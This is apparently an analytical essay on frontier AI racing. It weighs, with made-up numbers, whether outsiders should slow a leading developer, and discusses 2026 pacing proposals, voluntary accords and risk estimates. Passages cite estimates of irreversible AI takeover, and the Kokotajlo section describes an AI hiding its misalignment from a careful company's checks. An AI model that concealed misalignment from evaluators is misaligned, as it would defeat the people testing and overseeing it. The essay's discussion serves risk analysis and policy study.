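| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Large gap | Small gap | No gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | only the leader pauses, 3% risk | both race, 15% | both race, 15% |
| 1 | only the leader pauses, 3% | only the leader pauses, 7% | both pause or both race, 0% or 15% |
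| 2 | only the leader pauses, 3% | both pause, 0% | both pause or both race, 0% or 15% |
| 3 | both pause, 0% | both pause, 0% | both pause, 0% |

Weakening the leader can therefore help or harm. When *C* is 2, narrowing a large gap leads the runner-up to join the pause, because a state with a fair chance of winning safely has less reason to gamble. When *C* is 0.5, the same change makes the leader give up its pause, and the risk rises from 3% to 15%. If the gap closes completely and *C* is 1 or 2, each state will pause only if it expects the other to.

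Other changes look more reliable. If both governments come to believe that a catastrophe would be bad enough, they pause regardless of the gap. Reducing the winner's advantage, *W*, also lowers every threshold. With no gap, cutting *W* from 1 to 0.7 reduces how bad a catastrophe must be for a joint pause to last, from about 0.76 to 0.23. A believable promise to share the benefits of AI could therefore help more than weakening the leader, and wouldn't make anyone less careful.

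The model is limited because it assumes that each state chooses only once and that the loser of the race never builds its own superintelligence. Two of the researchers also work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for prohibiting superintelligence until people can build it safely. The model's formulas still show that the size of the gap matters in both directions.

### A bargain that needs the right gap

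A leader could also share other discoveries with a runner-up that agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. Stafford and Trager (2022) examine such a pact in *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they aren't making weapons. Stafford and Trager find that when winning is very valuable, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

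An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose winning is worth 100 more than losing, and research brings the runner-up another 5 even if it loses. The leader can offer knowledge that is worth 25 to the runner-up, but sharing it leaves the leader 10 worse off. The runner-up accepts if its chance *p* of overtaking is below 20%, because 25 is then greater than 100*p* + 5. The leader makes the offer if *p* is above 10%, because 100*p* is then greater than 10. A runner-up with a 3% chance therefore gets no offer and still does its research, and one with a 40% chance refuses the offer and races.

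Weakening a dominant leader could make this bargain possible by giving the leader something to fear, but it would make the bargain harder if the leader already had a close rival. Anthropic's public lead over OpenAI may be only weeks, so OpenAI is probably already too close to accept such a deal. The gap of several months between American and Chinese developers may be more suitable, though nobody knows how large the gap should be.

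Stafford and Trager also explain why the leader might have to share knowledge with the runner-up instead of paying it to stop. A runner-up that took payments and stopped its research would fall further behind, and the leader could eventually stop paying. Shared knowledge keeps the runner-up close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise. They find that the pact can work even without perfect monitoring. But a runner-up that can credibly return to the race remains a danger, so outsiders shouldn't treat its restraint as permanent.

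### The 2026 proposals to slow everyone

A common rule could achieve much more than weakening one developer, as it did in Gan's model. Several people inside the leading companies now want a rule like this.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They ask the US government only to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and don't say how fast that pace should be.

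Amodei had gone further in June, when he wanted mandatory tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September he proposed three steps: companies would admit embedded evaluators, developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He warns that some coordination between companies is legally difficult without government support. Competitors that agree to delay their products could face an antitrust case.

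OpenAI has been broadly supportive. It helped word the employees' letter, according to Axios, and Altman told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest". He and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. OpenAI has since proposed shared safety checks before laboratories build more capable AI. But a rival has its own reasons to welcome a slowdown. If the rule delays the leader first, the rival can catch up while agreeing with the leader's views on safety.

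The White House chose a looser approach. Its September accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary and sets no speed limit (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The audits may help outsiders judge each developer's caution, but the accord doesn't free a cautious developer from the pressure to keep up.

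In November, Amodei asked for legislation that would include a speed limit, requiring a company to wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh reports that Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, about four to six times the 14 days Anthropic has adopted on its own.

Such a wait sets a developer back further when the new model is more useful. A 90-day wait would set the developer back 45 days at its new speed if the model would double the speed of research, but only about eight days if the model would speed up research by 10%. The limit would therefore have the greatest effect when AI was improving itself fastest, which is when Amodei most wants to slow down.

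A law requiring a wait could still weaken the leader, depending on which models it covers. If it applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own wait does, a runner-up that matched the leader's latest model could use its own for research immediately. The leader might then lose several weeks of its lead with each new model. A law that covered every model above a fixed level of capability would make the runner-up wait too.

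### Do common rules protect the companies already in front?

Critics suspect that large companies ask for regulation because it will hurt smaller competitors. If tests, audits and embedded evaluators cost each developer $50 million a year, that would be about 0.06% of Anthropic's annualised revenue of $81 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. Rules that apply only above a high capability threshold would spare most start-ups, at least until they approached the frontier and faced costs that the leaders can easily afford.

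A speed limit could also protect the leaders by fixing the current order. In his September essay, Amodei promises developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Keeping that advantage makes the rule easier for a leader to accept, but the runner-up may see it as an agreement to stay second. Followers would prefer a rule that lets them catch up, which would be worse for the leader. Any common rule has to divide the commercial disadvantage among the companies, and they will presumably disagree about how.

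Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting Amodei decide. He agrees that an unregulated race for customers and investors is likely to produce the worst outcomes, but points out that Anthropic, Amodei's company, was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. Even if Amodei's concern is sincere, he stands to gain from rules that suit Anthropic. Legislators therefore have good reason to write the rules themselves and check which developers each rule would slow. His conflict of interest is a weaker reason to reject speed limits altogether, because a limit can be useful even if its proposer profits from it.

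Amodei partly answers this objection by asking for a law that other people would enforce. He also wants federal legislation to set a minimum standard and let states go further in most areas. A company seeking a single weak rule would be unlikely to request that.

A law may take a while. Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January and that their leaders support a bill, but that the White House may be unreceptive. If President Trump vetoed it, supporters would need two thirds of each house to override him. Another obstacle is that many voters would have savings at stake in a slowdown, even if they wanted one. Axios estimated in the summer that about 40% of the stock market depended on optimism about AI.

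## How sure must one be before weakening the leader?

A common rule could be years away, and the companies may reach dangerous capabilities first. People who can slow the leader would then have to decide whether to do so while unsure how careful it is. A small calculation shows how sure they would need to be. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates for Anthropic, OpenAI or any other company.

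### A calculation with made-up numbers

Let *p* be the chance that the leader is careful. A careful leader that keeps its lead has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, because it uses the time for safety work. If it stays in front but loses its margin over the runner-up, the chance is 25%. A careless leader has a 40% chance in either case, because it wouldn't have used the time for safety work. If the runner-up takes over, the chance is 30%. Weakening the leader puts the runner-up in front half the time, and the resulting delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points whoever ends up in front.

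If outsiders leave the leader alone, the risk is

0.10*p* + 0.40(1 − *p*) = 0.40 − 0.30*p*.

If they weaken it, the risk is

0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × [0.25*p* + 0.40(1 − *p*)] − 0.02 = 0.33 − 0.075*p*.

Weakening the leader lowers the risk only if *p* is below 0.07 / 0.225, or about 31%, so outsiders need to be more than about 69% sure that the leader is careless.

They need to be that sure because weakening a careful leader raises the risk more than weakening a careless one lowers it. Weakening a careless leader cuts the risk from 40% to 33%, a drop of 7 points, while weakening a careful one raises it from 10% to 25.5%, a rise of 15.5 points. The rise is more than twice the drop, so the leader has to be more than twice as likely to be careless as careful.

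The table shows how the threshold moves when one assumption changes.

| Assumption changed | Points gained if the leader is careless | Points lost if it is careful | Weaken only if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7 | 15.5 | 31% |
| runner-up carries 40% | 2 | 20.5 | 9% |
| runner-up carries 20% | 12 | 10.5 | 53% |
| weakening never changes the leader | 2 | 13 | 13% |

A runner-up that carries a 40% risk is as dangerous as a careless leader, so a change of leader never helps. Weakening the leader can then gain only the 2 points from delay, so outsiders would have to be 91% sure that the leader is careless before weakening it.

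If the runner-up carries a 20% risk, it is safer than a careless leader, and even safer than a careful leader that has lost its lead. Weakening the leader is then worthwhile even if it is slightly more likely to be careful than careless.

Weakening is harder to justify in the last row, where the leader is certain to stay in front, because much of the gain in the first row came from the chance of replacing a careless leader with a somewhat better runner-up. Without that chance, outsiders gain 2 points from the delay and risk destroying a lead that a careful company would have used. If weakening always put the runner-up in front, the threshold would rise to 40%. But if the runner-up carries a 40% risk, making the change of leader more certain would lower the threshold.

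Readers who think catastrophe is much less likely can divide every risk by five, including the 2 points, and the thresholds stay the same. Uncertainty about *p* also makes no difference here. Someone who thinks every value between 20% and 60% is equally likely should choose as if *p* were 40% and leave the leader alone. But *p* should already include the correction for noisy ratings. And because of the unilateralist's curse, anyone who can act alone should want stronger evidence than these thresholds require.

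### How much safety does a lead buy?

The calculation assumes that a careful leader's lead lowers the risk by 15 percentage points, from 25% to 10%. Nobody has measured this effect, but a few people have published judgements of how the risk depends on the time available.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gave figures, "for the sake of example", on the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that beats top experts at nearly all mental work. At full speed, this period would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. If the government capped each American company's risk, as estimated by outside assessors, the chance would fall to around 40% and the United States would still be ahead of China. The project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies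 halted, because China relies so much on their models and methods.

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, discussed a much longer slowdown with Rodriguez and Cox (2026). The team's new scenario, *AI 2040*, recommends that governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments follow this recommendation. Under current conditions, he thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people.

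| Time for safety work | Judged risk | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| almost none | 75% | AI Futures Project |
| up to about a year, with all American companies slowed | about 40% | AI Futures Project |
| about ten years, with an international agreement | about 15% | Kokotajlo |

These figures have less independent support than they seem to. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* notes that Ryan Greenblatt, another writer on AI risk, also gave 75% for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. But Greenblatt and Kokotajlo both co-wrote *AI 2040*. The paper's own model, which gives 47% for the best common rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months, starts from the project's 75%.

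None of these figures applies to one company's lead over another. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, comes closer by describing four plans. Plan A is an international agreement. In Plan B, the US government builds a lead of at least a year and uses it for safety research. In Plan C, the leading companies have some concern about alignment and try to gain time to work on it. In Plan D, the leading company has no such concern, and only a handful of its employees work on the danger. The difference between C and D is close to that between a careful leader and a careless one.

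Marsh gives no percentages, but he considers both C and D worse than B. He thinks that without government oversight, at least one company would be extremely likely to rush towards misaligned superintelligence. If he is right, 10% is far too low even for a careful leader, because its care wouldn't stop other companies from rushing.

The AI Futures Project's figures give a rough idea of how much a short lead might reduce risk. If it takes a full year to bring the risk down from 75% to 40%, each month saves about 3 points. A lead that saves 15 points would have to last five months, which is about the longest lead that public rankings suggest Anthropic has. A one-month lead would save 3 points, so a careful leader would carry a 22% risk with its lead and a 25% risk without it. The threshold would then rise from 31% to 67%, but it would be only 19% if the runner-up carried a 40% risk. When the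 lead is very short, outsiders learn more from asking whether the leader is safer than the runner-up than from asking whether it would use its time well.

But the AI Futures Project thinks time is most valuable late in AI development, partly because more capable AI systems can help with safety research. A careful leader that saved its one month for that stage might therefore gain much more than 3 points.

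Kokotajlo is more pessimistic about short leads. He told Rodriguez and Cox that a few months are probably not enough, because developers would have to stop and reassess several times and might have to restart some training runs with a different design. An AI system that understood its situation might also hide its misalignment until it no longer needed to, so a careful company could spend three months checking and find nothing. If a short lead protects no one for this reason, outsiders would lose almost nothing by weakening a careful leader, and the threshold rises to 93%.

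The 2 points from delay also need checking. In both the high-risk and the low-risk case in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a month of delay by every developer removes about 6% of the total hazard. If the starting risk is 35%, that lowers the risk by about 1.7 points, so a 2-point reduction would take a little over a month of delay.

At a *p* of 50%, weakening the leader is worthwhile only if the delay saves more than 6.25 points, which takes nearly four months at that rate. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is probably shorter than that, so outsiders could gain that much time only if slowing Anthropic also slowed OpenAI.

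### What is it worth to find out first?

Suppose *p* is 50%. Leaving the leader alone gives a risk of 25%, and weakening it gives about 29%. If outsiders could learn the leader's type before choosing, they would leave a careful leader alone, with a risk of 10%, and weaken a careless one, with a risk of 33%. The average is 21.5%, so knowing the leader's type would lower the risk by 3.5 points. That is more than the delay saves, and outsiders wouldn't have to harm a careful company to get it. The reduction is largest, 4.8 points, for someone whose *p* is exactly at the threshold.

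Real investigations are sometimes wrong. If an investigation identifies the leader's type correctly 80% of the time, the risk falls only to about 23.8%. If it is right less than 69% of the time, it can't change the decision of someone who starts out thinking the leader has a 50% chance of being careful. Even after a bad report, that chance would still be above 31%, which is too high to justify weakening the leader. Outsiders should therefore ask before investigating whether any likely finding would change their decision.

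Investigating the runner-up can also help. Suppose *p* is 25%, and the runner-up is equally likely to carry a 20% or a 40% risk. Outsiders who didn't know which risk it carried would weaken the leader, and the overall risk would be about 31.1%. If they found out first, they would leave the leader alone when the runner-up's risk was 40%, and the overall risk would fall to about 29.3%. Learning the leader's type would lower it further, to about 27.3%, but both are worth knowing.

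A better investigation would estimate each company's risk directly instead of sorting companies into careful and careless. The AI Futures Project proposes that embedded assessors each estimate every company's risk over a coming period, and that governments use a weighted average. METR's published risk report contains no such estimates, and companies would press assessors to keep the estimates low. Even so, rough estimates for Anthropic and OpenAI from the same assessors would be more useful than a very precise estimate for Anthropic alone.

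### When there is no time to investigate

At a *p* of 50%, waiting for the results adds no risk in this calculation, because outsiders would leave the leader alone in the meantime anyway. Waiting can add risk when they already have good reason to act. At a *p* of 20%, the risk is 31.5% if they weaken the leader now and 28.4% if they investigate first and get the answer in time. If the answer comes too late to act on, the leader has carried on undisturbed and the risk is 34%. Investigating first is therefore better unless the chance of being too late is above about 55%.

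Outsiders need enough time both to investigate and to act on what they find. If the investigation takes three months and the chosen way of slowing the leader takes another two to work, they have to start at least five months before the dangerous stage, or their findings will come too late to use.

That could easily happen if progress speeds up. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a developer at full speed takes about 15 months to get halfway to AI that surpasses human scientists and about three months to cover the rest, which carries three quarters of the danger. If a study as long as METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic began at the halfway point, it would leave about two weeks to slow the company down, too little time for most lawsuits or limits on chips.

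The AI Futures Project has a similar worry about delaying a slowdown of all American developers. By the time everyone agrees that AI has reached an important milestone, it may already have passed more dangerous ones, or the government may have changed its mind. Acting early would also give regulators practice. The project's staff agree that moderate limits are worth trying now but disagree about whether strict ones would help yet.

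Outsiders who run out of time to investigate have to choose on the evidence they have, but running out of time isn't in itself a reason to weaken the leader. Someone who thinks the leader is 50% likely to be cautious should still leave it alone, and only someone whose estimate is already below the threshold has a reason to hurry.

### What the calculation leaves out

Real races have more than two developers. Suppose that one time in five when the leader changes, a third company with a 50% risk takes the lead instead of the runner-up. The average risk after a change of leader then rises from 30% to 34%, and the threshold falls from 31% to 22%. A third company safer than the runner-up would raise the threshold. But extra rivals close behind the leader also reduce the time that outsiders can gain, which lowers the threshold however safe those rivals are.

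AI companies are probably similar in how cautious they are, because they hire from the same pool of researchers and face much the same pressure from investors. Four of them have retreated from their pledges to pause. So evidence that the leader is careless is also some evidence that the runner-up is. Suppose the runner-up carries a 40% risk if the leader is careless and a 20% risk if the leader is careful. The threshold then falls to 16%, because the runner-up is more dangerous in the case where outsiders most want to replace the leader. Learning whether the leader is careful is also worth less, 1 point instead of 3.5 when *p* is 50%.

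A leader whose AI works safely might still use it to seize power, which raises the threshold. If this possibility adds 3 percentage points of risk under a secure lead and none in a close race, the threshold becomes 44%. If a runner-up that took the lead would be equally secure, the threshold is 38%.

Damage to trust lowers the threshold. A company that expects safety-minded people to attack whoever is in front has less reason to let evaluators in or report its own accidents, and its rivals will draw the same lesson. If this adds 1 point to the risk from weakening the leader, the threshold falls to 27%. The damage is probably greatest when the decision depends on somebody's opinion of a company. The AI Futures Project points out that limits on computing power would apply equally to every frontier company, whereas a system based on assessors' judgements could let a government punish a company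 it dislikes.

The chance to reverse course can raise or lower the threshold. Suppose outsiders who weaken a careful leader have a 50% chance of discovering their mistake in time to restore its lead fully. The expected loss from weakening a careful leader then halves, and the threshold rises to 47%. A government that has stopped buying from a company can start again, so it may be in a similar position, though a lead of a few weeks could be gone by then.

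The decision to leave the leader alone can also be reversible. If outsiders leave a careless leader alone but have a 50% chance of discovering its carelessness and can still weaken it with the same effect, acting now gains them only half as much, and the threshold falls to 18%. This applies to a researcher considering taking a team to the runner-up, because the team can still leave next month, but the leader may never get it back after it leaves.
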